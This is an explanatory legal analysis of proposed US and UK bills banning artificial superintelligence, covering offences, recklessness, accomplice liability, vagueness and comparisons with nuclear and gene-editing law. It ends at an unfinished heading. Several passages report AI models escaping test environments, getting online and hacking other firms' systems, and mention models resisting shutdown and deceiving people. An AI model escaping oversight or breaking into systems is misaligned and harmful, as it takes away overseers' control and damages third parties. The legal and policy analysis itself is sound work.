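# Criminal and Civil Liability for Taking Part in Prohibited AI Development

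## What a ban on AI development would prohibit, and who could be liable

A ban on AI development is a law that forbids people to build, train or materially advance a certain kind of AI system, whatever its intended use. Most existing AI law instead lets companies build what they like, but then requires them to test the product, disclose facts about it or keep it away from certain tasks. Legislators have mainly considered banning the development of artificial superintelligence (ASI), which roughly means AI that outperforms people at most intellectual work or that could overpower a government.

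In September 2026, legislators in the United States and the United Kingdom introduced bills to ban artificial superintelligence (ASI). Neither is law. Both would impose prison sentences on individuals, which raises the questions of who could be convicted and what prosecutors would have to prove.

### The American bill

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026. Sanders introduced it in the Senate on 23 September as S. 5493, and Casar introduced it in the House a day later as H.R. 10538, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. The sponsors cited events of that summer as their reasons. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all acknowledged that some of their AI systems had escaped control and hacked into other companies'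 computers, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, an announcement from the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders. According to the same announcement, these companies had once promised to halt development if their safeguards fell behind.

The bill combines a permanent ban on artificial superintelligence (ASI) with a temporary pause. The sponsors' description of ASI changed within three weeks. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary by Sanders and Casar released with the announcement, included any system that matched human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. By 23 September, they described ASI as a system that exceeded human performance across most domains or was capable enough to destroy or disempower humanity, according to the press release in the Orlando Advocate's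 *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. The later description would cover fewer systems. The bill would prohibit anyone from developing, deploying, acquiring or distributing ASI, and would also restrict some systems that fall short of ASI but have dangerous capabilities, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*.

The pause goes much further. It would apply to systems trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations, a threshold that the head of a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would adjust every year. The Standard reports that until the department had its staff and safety rules in place, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune such a system, or deploy an unreleased one. The European Union already presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations carries systemic risk. So the pause would stop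 work that the large AI companies are doing now, whatever the prospects for superintelligence.

The first announcement proposed up to 20 years in prison for individuals, which the sponsors likened to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons, and a "corporate death penalty", meaning dissolution, for companies. The introduced bill seems more selective. Tom's Guide describes prison terms for certain company decision-makers, and for individuals outside any company, who recklessly violate the law. Other people could face a ten-year ban from the AI industry.

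Both versions went to committee and were still there in November. In September the bill faced long odds in a Republican Congress, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. Democrats then won both chambers in the midterm elections, according to Landes in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*. Sanders intends to revive the bill when the new Congress meets in January, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*. He will have to reintroduce it, because unfinished bills lapse at the end of each two-year Congress. The election improves the bill's chances of a hearing more than its chances of becoming law, because President Trump has resisted federal oversight of AI and overriding a veto takes two thirds of both chambers.

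### The British bill

ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against superintelligence, drafted the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill with help from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg (ControlAI, *UK ASI Draft Bill*). Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced it on 8 September 2026 with cross-party support (Miotti, *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*). It is a private member's bill, meaning that an MP, rather than the government, brought it. Such bills very rarely become law because the government controls most parliamentary time (Pinsent Masons, *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*).

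The government declined to back the bill but did not rule out narrower measures on national security (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*). A week later, more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to reconsider, and the government answered that a ban was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). Sobel counts over 125 parliamentarians in a wider coalition, but their shared call is for binding regulation of the most powerful AI, which is a looser commitment than support for his bill. Parliament listed the second reading for 13 November, and Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* predicted that the bill would get little further.

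Burnham has since called for four AI safeguards, none of which would forbid anyone to build a given class of system. They are human control, openness about risks and incidents, independent assessment of companies, and public benefit, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. On 30 November he told a committee of MPs that AI was at a tipping point and that he wanted the G20 countries to sign a "Manchester compact" in November 2027, as the Associated Press reported in *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

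The published draft of ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* defines ASI differently from the American drafts, as an AI system that can seriously damage the security of the United Kingdom because it can neutralise, displace or get round the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. The definition doesn't use a comparison with human intelligence or a computing threshold. The bill also sets rules for "precursors", which bring ASI closer. A precursor may be a resource (mainly computing power), a capability (such as breaking into computer networks without human direction) or a research objective (such as getting AI systems to do AI research).

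The maximum sentence for an individual is life imprisonment, including for intentional work on automated AI research. A researcher could therefore commit one of the most serious offences in the draft even if the work never produced a superintelligence. Miotti, whose organisation has also circulated a draft among congressional offices in Washington, presents that draft as a narrow ban that leaves other AI development free. The British draft would be hard to keep that narrow, because its listed capabilities include persuasion and the design of high-risk technology, and general-purpose models tend to improve at these as they improve at everything else.

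### How the law in force differs

The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 is the best-known law that bans some AI practices outright. Article 5 prohibits practices including social scoring, manipulation that causes significant harm, and building facial recognition databases by indiscriminately scraping images. A company that breaks Article 5 risks an administrative fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The maximum is €15 million or 3% for providers of general-purpose models that breach the duties specific to them.

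For a large company, those sums are of the same order as the British draft's fine for developing ASI, which could reach 10% of turnover. The Act itself, however, imposes no prison sentences. Its prohibitions apply to selling, supplying or using a system, and it exempts most research and testing before release. A developer that trained a dangerous system but kept it in the laboratory would therefore fall largely outside Article 5, whereas both September bills target such developers.

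American states have relied on disclosure laws, which let a company continue its work if it documents that work properly. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents, and lets the state attorney general seek civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act is similar, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. In September 2026, Newsom ordered officials to speed up a California law that calls for independent oversight of AI companies, the Los Angeles Times reported.

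The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill introduced in September 2025 by Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, would go further than requiring disclosure but stop short of a ban. It would create an evaluation programme at the Department of Energy. Developers of the most advanced systems would have to take part and could not deploy a system unless they did. Violators would face a civil fine of at least $1 million a day, or about $365 million for a full year at the minimum rate. That would ruin a small laboratory, but a company that spends tens of billions of dollars on data centres could treat it as a cost of doing business unless a court went well above the minimum. Prison terms address this problem because executives would have to serve them personally and could not pass them on to shareholders.

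### Criminal, regulatory and tort liability

A public prosecutor brings a criminal case on behalf of the state and must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. A conviction can lead to prison, a fine or the forfeiture of property. The purpose is to punish, to deter and to mark the conduct publicly as wrong.

Agencies such as data protection authorities and financial supervisors enforce regulatory liability. An agency may fine a company, withdraw its licence or order it to stop, usually on proof that a breach is more likely than not. In many systems the agency makes the decision itself, and the company can then appeal. Because the aim is compliance, the agency can act over a missing form or a skipped test before anyone is harmed.

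A tort is a civil wrong for which the injured person can sue. The claimant has to show that the defendant is more likely than not responsible for the damage. This usually means proving carelessness, but strict liability, which covers some defective products, requires no proof of fault. If the claim succeeds, the court awards damages, mainly to put the claimant back in the position they were in before the wrong.

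One event can lead to civil, regulatory and criminal liability. According to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?*, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had escaped a controlled test environment and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Hugging Face could in principle sue for the cost of the repairs. A regulator could ask whether OpenAI had met its testing and reporting duties, even if the repairs had cost nothing. A prosecutor would have the hardest task. Computer-crime statutes such as the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act mostly cover people who break into systems intentionally, so the prosecutor would have to find a person who intended this intrusion.

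ControlAI's draft sets prison terms for developers and civil penalties for computing suppliers who neglect their monitoring duties. It does not add tort liability, so victims get no new right to sue.

### The four states of mind

Most serious crimes require a guilty state of mind, which lawyers call the mental element, as well as a forbidden act. The American Law Institute's Model Penal Code of 1962, which many US states have drawn on, ranks four such mental states, and English law uses much the same ones.

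- **Intention** means that the result is the person's aim. The head of a laboratory orders a training run in order to produce a system that outperforms people in most fields.
- **Knowledge** means awareness that a fact is true, or that a result is practically certain. An engineer at a cloud company reads that laboratory's plan and assigns it the chips anyway. She does not care whether the project succeeds, but she knows what it is.
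- **Recklessness** means taking an unjustified risk. A manager sees that each version of a model resists shutdown more skilfully than the last, and approves a larger run. Under the Model Penal Code the person must have been aware of the risk. Other laws are stricter, and the British draft would also reach some people who never gave the risk proper thought.
- **Negligence** means failing to notice or guard against a risk that a reasonable person would have dealt with. A developer and its testing contractor each assume that the other has cut a system's internet connection. Something like this seems to have happened at Anthropic, whose models got online during tests because of a misunderstanding with an evaluation partner, as Mondaq reports; whether a reasonable developer would have checked is what a court would have to decide.

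Negligence is the usual basis for a tort claim but is rarely enough for a serious crime. Recklessness is probably the most important mental state for a ban on ASI, because a company may sincerely say that it is building a better assistant or a tool for chemists, and a law that required intention would not cover it. Both bills therefore provide for prison where the accused was reckless.

### The people within reach

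An advanced AI project involves many people, including some who don't work for the company that runs it. Executives approve the work. Under the British draft, judges would consider an offender's seniority and control when passing sentence. Researchers and engineers carry out the work, and the two bills seem to treat this group differently. The British draft would treat any individual who participates in the forbidden activities as having committed the offence, subject to a defence, while the American prison terms appear to apply only to decision-makers and people who act on their own account. Some researchers and engineers still favour a ban, including a safety researcher at OpenAI and a software engineer at Google DeepMind whom the Los Angeles Times quotes in support of the American bill.

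Cloud companies and chip makers provide the computing power, and investors provide the money. These outsiders can be liable as accomplices if they help or encourage someone else to commit a crime. The law can also make the help a crime in itself, as terrorism law does with "material support", meaning money, goods, services, training or staff for a forbidden group. People who keep the training logs and test results may be tempted to destroy them, and ControlAI proposed making concealment a separate offence. Company directors also have duties to the company itself. In Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, these include a duty of oversight, which requires directors to make a good-faith effort to monitor central legal risks and act on warnings.

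| Person or firm | Part in a banned project | Possible criminal liability | Possible regulatory or private liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executives | Approve the project and direct it | The main offence | Ban from the industry; tort claims for their own carelessness |
| Researchers and engineers | Design, train and test the system | The main offence, or accomplice liability | Ban from the industry; tort claims, which the employer usually ends up paying |
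| Cloud and chip suppliers | Provide computing power | Accomplice liability; material support | Civil penalties for failing to monitor customers; tort claims |
| Investors and other funders | Provide money | Accomplice liability; material support | Loss of the investment; rarely more, since shareholders have limited liability |
| Record keepers | Hold logs, test results and messages | Concealing or destroying evidence | Penalties for missing records; adverse findings in a lawsuit |
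| Directors | Supervise the company | The main offence, if they took part in it | Claims on the company's behalf for breach of the oversight duty |
| The company | Employs the staff and owns the system | Fines, forfeiture, dissolution | Loss of authorisation; damages, as far as its assets and insurance go |

### Acting before the harm

The main difficulty is timing. A ban has to work before the system exists, because a finished superintelligence, as the bills define it, might be able to defeat the authorities who would enforce the law. Tort law usually applies only after somebody has been harmed. This is true of the examples in Pinsent Masons' summary of a British legal taskforce's work. The taskforce thought that English private law could make an employer liable for AI harms when staff misuse AI, a doctor or auditor liable for relying on it without reasonable care, and a producer liable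 under product liability rules. A person who lives next door to an AI laboratory has no claim for damages merely because its project might succeed next year.

Courts can forbid a threatened wrong by injunction, but they generally want proof that serious harm is close. With ASI, that is in dispute. The UK's AI Security Institute described itself as "highly uncertain" about the pace of progress, IBTimes UK reports. Tort law can still influence conduct in advance, since a company that expects to pay for damage has a reason to avoid it. This deterrent effect is plausible for harm on the scale of a hacked website, but much less so for harm that would exceed everything the company owns or leave no court to hear the claim.

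Criminal and regulatory law allow earlier intervention. Possessing explosives for an unlawful purpose is already a crime, even if nothing explodes. Under the British draft, a minister could halt work on a system for up to six months at a time even if its developer had broken no rule. But a prosecutor who acts before any harm occurs must persuade a jury of a danger that may be shown only by test results and expert opinion. Early intervention also brings more ordinary work under suspicion. A team may train a model to break into networks unaided in order to find weaknesses before criminals do, but under the British draft, a material improvement in that skill would be enough for a court to presume a substantial risk of ASI.

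## Defining the crime: the forbidden act and the state of mind

A prosecutor who charged that team would have to prove that its members did something the law forbids and did it with the required state of mind. A statute that describes the forbidden act loosely needs a mental element that protects people who meant no harm. If the statute sets a low mental requirement, it has to define the act clearly enough for people to recognise it before they commit it.

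### The British offences

ControlAI had a full draft by May 2026 and published its proposed law on 7 September, the day before Sobel introduced the bill, as MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026) reported. House of Commons rules let an MP introduce a private member's bill with only a title and add the text later, so the wording MPs debate could differ from the May draft.

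Section 3 of that draft defines ASI by what a system can do to the state, so a system can qualify without attacking anyone or acting alone. A program that let a handful of people disable police communications across the country might qualify, though few would call it superintelligent. An AI that outclassed every living scientist would not qualify if it had no means of defeating or evading the authorities. Sobel's proposed AI "kill switch" amendment was narrower. According to ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, it covered systems that can "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability", which on its face requires autonomy and all three effects.

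The draft does require autonomy for the precursor skills in section 5. The Home Secretary would have to list four of them: breaking into computer networks, manipulating people, acquiring financial resources, and developing high-risk technology such as biological weapons. A system has one of these skills only if it can exercise it "independently", meaning that any human involvement is nominal, amounts to following the system's directions, or is otherwise too slight to count as control. Manipulation means persuading people to take actions that a reasonable person would expect to cause serious harm. It excludes the expression of opinions that human rights law protects, so a model that was only good at changing minds about tax policy would not count.

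Section 6 covers "accelerants", research objectives that would make ASI much easier to build. The only one the draft names is automated AI research, in which AI systems choose the hypotheses, design the experiments or train other models with "material autonomy". A system lacks material autonomy if a person has specified or approved its objectives and methods before each material stage. This looks like a loophole, because section 5 disregards nominal or perfunctory human involvement but section 6 has no such rule. A laboratory might therefore stay within the law by having an employee approve each stage without reviewing it properly.

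Under section 7, a person commits an offence by intentionally engaging in activities designed to develop an ASI system or to facilitate its development, or by engaging in activities with reckless disregard for the risk of doing either. A person can commit the intentional offence without trying to build ASI, because section 7(2) counts any activity designed to produce a material improvement in a precursor skill as an activity designed to facilitate ASI.

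The members of the security team intend to improve their model's hacking skill. On a literal reading of the draft, they have therefore intentionally facilitated the development of ASI, even if none of them has ever thought about ASI, and they could go to prison for life. English judges presume that Parliament does not mean people to be convicted of serious crimes without a guilty mind. But these defendants did intend the act that the draft describes, so the presumption may not help them.

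Section 7(3) rules out the defences that defendants charged with the intentional offence would probably try, namely that they meant to produce benefits, that they followed a voluntary safety code, or that the work was an adjunct to research for other purposes. The draft also contains no exemption for defensive security research, so Parliament would have to add one if it wanted to keep that research legal.

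### Recklessness under the British draft

Those exclusions do not apply to the reckless offence, which section 8 defines. The offence requires a substantial risk that the person's activities could develop ASI or facilitate its development. The person must also have failed to give that risk due consideration, or gone ahead despite it, where a reasonable person with the same knowledge, expertise and resources would not have done so.

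English law has tried a similar rule before. In *R v Caldwell* (1981), the House of Lords held that a person could be reckless without having thought about an obvious risk. The rule was harsh on people who could not have seen the danger. The Lords abandoned it for criminal damage in *R v G* (2003), a case in which two boys aged 11 and 12 had set light to newspapers behind a shop and caused about £1 million of damage. The draft avoids much of that harshness because it compares the accused with someone equally well informed, so a junior engineer would not need a research director's foresight. It would still allow a life sentence for failing to think hard enough, which English law already permits for gross negligence manslaughter, but only when somebody has died.

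Two presumptions help the prosecution. Section 8(2) presumes a substantial risk from improved precursor skills, even if the accused's activities had only a material connection with the improvement. Under section 8(3), failure to follow the precautions that ministers prescribe, such as filtering dangerous material out of training data, is enough to establish recklessness if the failure bears on the risk and there is no evidence to the contrary. Section 8(2) does not mention contrary evidence, so a judge would have to decide whether a defendant may rebut that presumption by showing that, say, a modest gain in hacking skill brought nobody closer to ASI. The courts would probably allow it, since the Human Rights Act 1998 requires them to read legislation compatibly with the presumption of innocence where they can.

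A developer's extra precautions count in its favour, but the court must disregard them to the extent that they manage the dangers of an ASI system instead of preventing anyone from building it. This could exclude much of what laboratories call safety work, including secure containment and training a model to accept shutdown. The drafters presumably reasoned that containment may fail against a system able to outmanoeuvre the state. A court could therefore treat a careful laboratory and a careless one the same on this point if both were heading towards ASI.

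Life imprisonment is the maximum sentence under section 17 for both the intentional and the reckless offence. In sentencing, the judge must consider any steps the offender took to limit the risk and any cooperation with the authorities. Containment work could therefore lead to a shorter sentence, but it would not prevent a conviction. Failing to take the prescribed precautions is a separate and much lesser offence, punishable under the draft only by a fine.

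### The American offence

According to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, the introduced American bill follows the sponsors' later description of ASI. A system qualifies if it either surpasses people in most domains or is able to destroy or disempower humanity. The summary that Sanders and Casar released on 3 September also covered systems that only match human performance. By dropping these, the sponsors appear to have removed roughly what the industry calls artificial general intelligence from the permanent ban, though not from the temporary pause. The 23 September release in the Orlando Advocate also omits the summary's wording about systems that someone could easily modify. If the bill itself omits that wording, a company might argue that a powerful model with some of its abilities switched off was not ASI.

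The second part of the definition also changed. The summary gave overthrowing "or undermining" the US government as an example of disempowering humanity, while the release mentions only overthrowing it. The narrower wording is better for criminal law, because people often accuse one another of undermining the government.

Casar highlighted the bill's ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the capacity to deceive humans, to modify their own functions, or to give "uplift" (meaningful help) to the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). He also told reporters that the bill targets recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build more advanced versions of themselves without human input, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban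 AI Superintelligence*. Without a threshold of skill or harm, the deception characteristic could cover products already on sale, because many existing language models can mislead a person when instructed to.

The maximum remains 20 years for decision-makers and unaffiliated individuals who recklessly violate the bill, Tom's Guide reports. Federal courts ordinarily require awareness of the risk for recklessness, as the Model Penal Code does. Unless the bill defines recklessness differently, an executive who never considered that a training run might produce ASI would have a defence in the United States but not under the British draft.

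The 20-year maximum sentence may apply to much more than building superintelligence. Both September announcements describe penalties for anyone who attempts to violate or circumvent the "pauses and prohibitions" in the bill. Under that description, an executive who approved the fine-tuning of a large existing model during the pause could face the same maximum as one who built a system capable of overthrowing the government. The Los Angeles Times reported that the maximum applies "in some cases", so the bill may distinguish between the two, as a fair statute would need to.

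### Outcome, capability or computing power

The bills use three kinds of line. An outcome line forbids superintelligence itself, a capability line forbids a testable skill, and an input line forbids training above a certain amount of computing power. The three give quite different results when a system does not turn out as its makers expected.

Suppose a company trains a general model to write better software and plans to use 3 × 10²⁵ computing operations. Engineers filter material about hacking out of the training data and expect no progress in that area. Two thirds of the way through training, a routine test shows that the model can break into a well-defended network with no human help, and nobody at the company can explain why.

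The input line is the easiest to apply. The run passes the American threshold of 10²⁵ operations a third of the way through, and the company knew from its own plan that it would. A cluster of 10,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, performs 4 × 10¹⁸ in total and reaches 10²⁵ in about 29 days. The computing logs would record the total, so no expert on intelligence would have to testify. But the company's guilt would not depend on the hacking. It would be just as guilty if the model had turned out harmless, while a rival that reached the same skill with 9 × 10²⁴ operations and a better algorithm would have stayed below the line.

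It is unclear whether a model skilled at hacking would cross the outcome line. It does not fit the first part of the American definition, because hacking skill does not amount to outperforming people in most domains. Under the British definition, experts would have to say whether a model that can enter a well-defended network could also get round the police or the intelligence services and so seriously damage national security. They could reasonably disagree, and nobody should run the experiment that would settle the question. The reckless offence is easier to prove, since it requires only a substantial risk of developing or facilitating ASI, but the jury would still have to estimate how close the model had come to a kind of system that has never existed.

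The capability line fits these facts best, because the discovery is the event the law is meant to address. Under the British draft, the court would presume a substantial risk from the improvement, whether or not anyone expected it. The company would not automatically be guilty. It had filtered the data, and if its managers stopped the run and took the result seriously, a jury would have little reason to call them reckless. Their position would be far worse if they finished the remaining third of the run, because section 8 requires the court to consider any failure to act on test results, and section 10 treats each day the activity continues as a new offence.

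Tom's Guide reports that under the American bill, the new Department of Artificial Intelligence could order the company to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet, modify it or disable it. If the company did not expect the system to be dangerous, such an order seems a better response than prosecution.

Capability tests have weaknesses of their own. They come late, since a model must be trained before anyone can test it. They also establish only a lower limit on what the model can do, because failing to get it to perform a task doesn't prove that it can't. And a company that fears the result may test less. The British draft discourages this somewhat, because a developer that avoided testing would struggle to show that it had given the risk due consideration.

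Each line therefore seems best used for a different purpose. A computing threshold suits a licensing rule, with moderate penalties for training without a licence, because companies and inspectors can check it in advance. Long prison terms are easier to justify for people who continue after seeing a warning sign in test results. An outcome definition works best against someone who sets out to build ASI and leaves a record of that aim. Such people may be easier to find than expected, since several companies have announced superintelligence as their goal.

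### Whether the definitions are too vague

People must be able to tell in advance what conduct is criminal. In the United States this is a constitutional rule, and courts can strike down a criminal statute that gives ordinary people no fair notice or lets police and prosecutors decide whom it covers. The American definition of ASI is open to this challenge. It compares a system with "human" performance, which might mean that of the average adult or the best specialist. It also refers to most domains, but there is no agreed list of domains. Depending on the list used, a prosecutor could argue that current chatbots already qualify, or a defence lawyer could argue that no system will qualify until robots can do physical work such as plumbing.

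The Supreme Court's decision in *Johnson v. United States* (2015) suggests how such a challenge might go. The Court struck down part of a sentencing law that applied to earlier crimes involving a serious potential risk of physical injury, because judges had to imagine the ordinary version of each crime and guess how dangerous it was. The Court added that it did not doubt the validity of laws under which a jury judges the risk created by what a defendant actually did. An ASI ban would share features with both kinds of law. The jury would examine a real training run, which favours the ban, but would have to compare it with a hypothetical machine.

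British judges cannot strike down an Act of Parliament, but they can interpret it narrowly or declare it incompatible with Article 7 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which requires criminal offences to be reasonably clear. They also tolerate a good deal of open-ended language. In *R v Misra* (2004), the Court of Appeal rejected a vagueness challenge to gross negligence manslaughter, an offence in which the jury decides whether the defendant's negligence was bad enough to be criminal. The British definition of ASI would probably survive a similar challenge, although manslaughter requires an actual death, so the jury does not have to decide whether one was possible in principle.

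Supporters of a ban can reply that few prosecutions would depend on the definition of ASI, because the precursor rules describe conduct that people can test. This is a good answer for hacking, since a regulator could build a standard set of protected networks, specify the conditions, and publish the success rate that counts as a material improvement. It is weaker for manipulation, because nobody can ethically test whether a model can talk people into seriously harming themselves, and results from milder experiments may not carry over.

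The British draft is also less precise than a law based on precursors could be. An improvement is "material" if a relevant expert would consider it a meaningful increase in the system's capacity, and ministers' numerical thresholds would count as evidence without being conclusive. That definition applies only to the section on precautions, so the term is undefined in the sections that carry life imprisonment. Ministers could add new precursor skills by regulation, with Parliament's approval, and so widen a crime punishable by life imprisonment without a new Act. Some cross-references are also wrong. For example, the penalty for ignoring precautions refers to a subsection about ministers reviewing their own assessments. Parliamentary drafters could fix these problems fairly easily, and they should, so that courts don't have to guess what the law means.

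Companies can design around a precise rule. The 1994 US assault weapons ban covered some rifles by name and others by features such as a folding stock or a bayonet mount. Manufacturers removed enough features to comply and kept selling rifles that fired in much the same way. An AI company could similarly train a model to score just below a published hacking threshold. Backing the specific offences with a broad one based on outcomes would make this riskier, which is probably the best argument for keeping a vague definition in the bill.

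Advance approval would help with the problem of notice. According to Roll Call, the American bill would require companies to submit plans to the new department before development and obtain final approval before public deployment. A company that kept to an approved plan would have good evidence that it had not been reckless. This would help only where approval is available, and during the pause the department would not yet be ready to approve anything.

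### Earlier bans on making something

Criminal law already punishes people for making certain things, whatever happens afterwards. The Atomic Energy Act, the example closest to the sponsors' own comparison, makes it unlawful to knowingly participate in the development of an atomic weapon without government authority (42 USC 2122). The Act defines an atomic weapon as a device that uses atomic energy and whose principal purpose is use as a weapon, or as a prototype or test device for one. This definition protects engineers at nuclear power stations. AI developers would have no such protection under an ASI ban, because a general-purpose model has no principal purpose in this sense, and the same training run might produce a coding assistant or something much more dangerous.

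The nuclear offence can apply long before a weapon exists. In 2010 a federal grand jury indicted Pedro Leonardo Mascheroni, a physicist who had worked at Los Alamos National Laboratory, on charges that included conspiring to take part in developing an atomic weapon for Venezuela. He had been dealing with an undercover FBI agent posing as a Venezuelan official. Mascheroni later pleaded guilty to charges over classified weapons data, and a judge sentenced him to five years in prison in 2015. The case shows that prosecutors can act early when a suspect has stated his purpose, but it is a less useful guide to prosecuting a company that insists it is building something else.

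Britain has also written an offence specifically for AI tools. The Crime and Policing Bill, which the government introduced in February 2025, set out a maximum of five years in prison for making, adapting, possessing or supplying an AI tool for generating images of child sexual abuse. The offence covers only tools made or adapted for that use, so it excludes general image generators, even if a determined user could misuse them. This also gives the jury something concrete to look for, such as a model fine-tuned on illegal pictures. In November 2025 the government proposed letting authorised organisations test models for this ability, because testers had feared committing a crime. The ASI draft would create the same difficulty for people who increase a model's hacking skill to study it, and it has no equivalent exemption.

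The case of He Jiankui shows the difficulty of prosecuting an act that no criminal statute specifically covers. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited as embryos. Chinese guidelines already forbade the procedure, but it was not a crime in itself. Prosecutors charged him with practising medicine illegally, and in December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan. Two colleagues received shorter sentences. The charge succeeded because he had treated patients without the required qualifications, so a licensed doctor might have been much harder to convict.

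China then made it a specific crime, from March 2021, to implant a gene-edited or cloned human embryo in a person or an animal. The offence covers a single physical act that a doctor can hardly perform by accident, and it excludes laboratory research on embryos. AI development has few moments as distinct as implantation. Two are starting a training run above a computing threshold and releasing a model, but a dangerous ability may appear between them without anybody noticing.

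### How the sentences compare

| Offence | Forbidden act | Mental element | Prison term for an individual |
|---|---|---|---|
| British draft, section 7(1)(a) | Activities designed to develop or facilitate ASI, including by improving precursor skills | Intention | Up to life |
| British draft, section 7(1)(b) | Activities that create a substantial risk of developing or facilitating ASI | Recklessness, including failure to give the risk due consideration | Up to life |
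| British draft, section 14 | Automated AI research | Intention | Up to life |
| American bill | Violating the ban or, apparently, the pause | Recklessness | Up to 20 years, for certain decision-makers and unaffiliated individuals |
| US Atomic Energy Act | Participating in the development of an atomic weapon | Knowledge | 25 years to life |
| UK image-generator offence, as introduced in 2025 | Making or adapting a tool for generating child abuse images | Depends mainly on the purpose of the tool | Up to 5 years |
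| Chinese embryo offence | Implanting an edited or cloned embryo | Intention | Up to 3 years, or 3 to 7 in especially serious cases |

The sponsors' claim that 20 years resembles the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons is only loosely right. Under 42 USC 2272, a person who violates the ban on developing atomic weapons faces between 25 years and life in prison, so even the minimum is longer than the ASI bill's 20-year maximum. Twenty years does match the maximum under 18 USC 832, a separate statute on helping the weapons programme of a foreign terrorist power. One would expect the bill's maximum to be lower than that of the main nuclear offence, because prosecutors would only have to prove recklessness, a less guilty state of mind than the knowledge the Atomic Energy Act requires.

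The British draft does not make that adjustment. Its maximum sentence of life imprisonment matches existing British law on weapons of mass destruction. The Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001 sets the same maximum for developing a nuclear weapon, as does the Chemical Weapons Act 1996 for a chemical one. But the draft applies this maximum both to a director who sets out to build ASI and to a researcher who failed to think carefully enough about the risk, and leaves it entirely to the sentencing judge to distinguish between them.

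## Employees, researchers and managers who take part

A judge has to compare a director's blame with a junior researcher's only if both are guilty. Thousands of people may work on a large AI system, and much of what they do looks harmless on its own, such as replacing faulty chips or ranking a model's answers. Courts already have rules for deciding which members of a group share in its crime, and most require a person to know roughly what the group is doing. ControlAI's draft largely drops that requirement.

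### Helping, agreeing and trying

American federal law treats a helper as guilty of the crime itself. Under 18 USC 2, anyone who "aids, abets, counsels, commands, induces or procures" a federal offence faces the same punishment as the person who commits it. The section automatically applies to new federal crimes, so the American bill would not have to mention accomplices.

The Supreme Court explained what accomplice liability requires in *Rosemond v. United States* (2014), a case about a marijuana sale that ended in gunfire. A helper must do something that furthers at least one part of the crime, and must intend the whole crime, including the use of a gun if the charge depends on one. Someone who takes an active part and knows about the gun has that intention, provided he learned of it early enough to walk away. An engineer who writes code for a banned training run has clearly done enough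 to help, but it is harder to determine whether she knew what made the run illegal while she could still leave.

English law has been similar since *R v Jogee* (2016). Ameen Jogee had shouted encouragement to a friend, who then stabbed a man to death. Under the earlier rule, a person who joined in one crime could be guilty of murder merely for foreseeing that a companion might kill. The Supreme Court abandoned that rule. An accomplice must now intend to help or encourage the crime and know the facts that make it criminal. Foresight is only evidence of intention, so a jury could acquit a researcher who thought her employer might be building ASI but hoped it was not.

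Conspiracy is an agreement to commit a crime, and people can be guilty of it even if the crime never happens. The general federal statute, 18 USC 371, carries up to five years in prison and requires one member to take some step towards the goal. Federal conspirators can also be guilty of crimes that other members foreseeably commit for the group. English law has no such extension, but it lets judges punish a conspiracy as severely as the crime itself. It also requires conspirators to intend or know the relevant facts, even if the crime itself requires less. Two managers who agreed on a training run without ever considering the risk could therefore be guilty of committing the British draft's reckless offence together, but not of conspiring to commit it.

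The law of attempt would add little to the British draft, which already covers activities designed to develop ASI whether or not they succeed. It matters more in the United States, where no general statute punishes attempts at federal crimes, though the sponsors' summaries mention people who attempt to violate the ban. Federal courts usually require an intention to commit the crime, so an executive who was merely reckless would not be guilty of attempt. They usually also require a substantial step towards the crime, which might include installing the chips for a training run that never starts.

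A company can try to protect its staff by telling them as little as possible, but under the doctrine of wilful blindness, courts treat deliberately avoiding the truth much like knowing it. In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a manufacturer copied a rival's deep fryer, then asked a lawyer to check for patent problems without telling him about the copying. The US Supreme Court held that a wilfully blind person must believe that a fact is highly probable and take deliberate steps to avoid learning it. The Court took this test from criminal law, although the case was a civil patent dispute. English courts similarly let a jury infer knowledge when someone suspected the truth and chose not to ask. Under either approach, an employee who never became suspicious is not wilfully blind, however obvious the truth was to others.

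### Section 22 and the burden of proof

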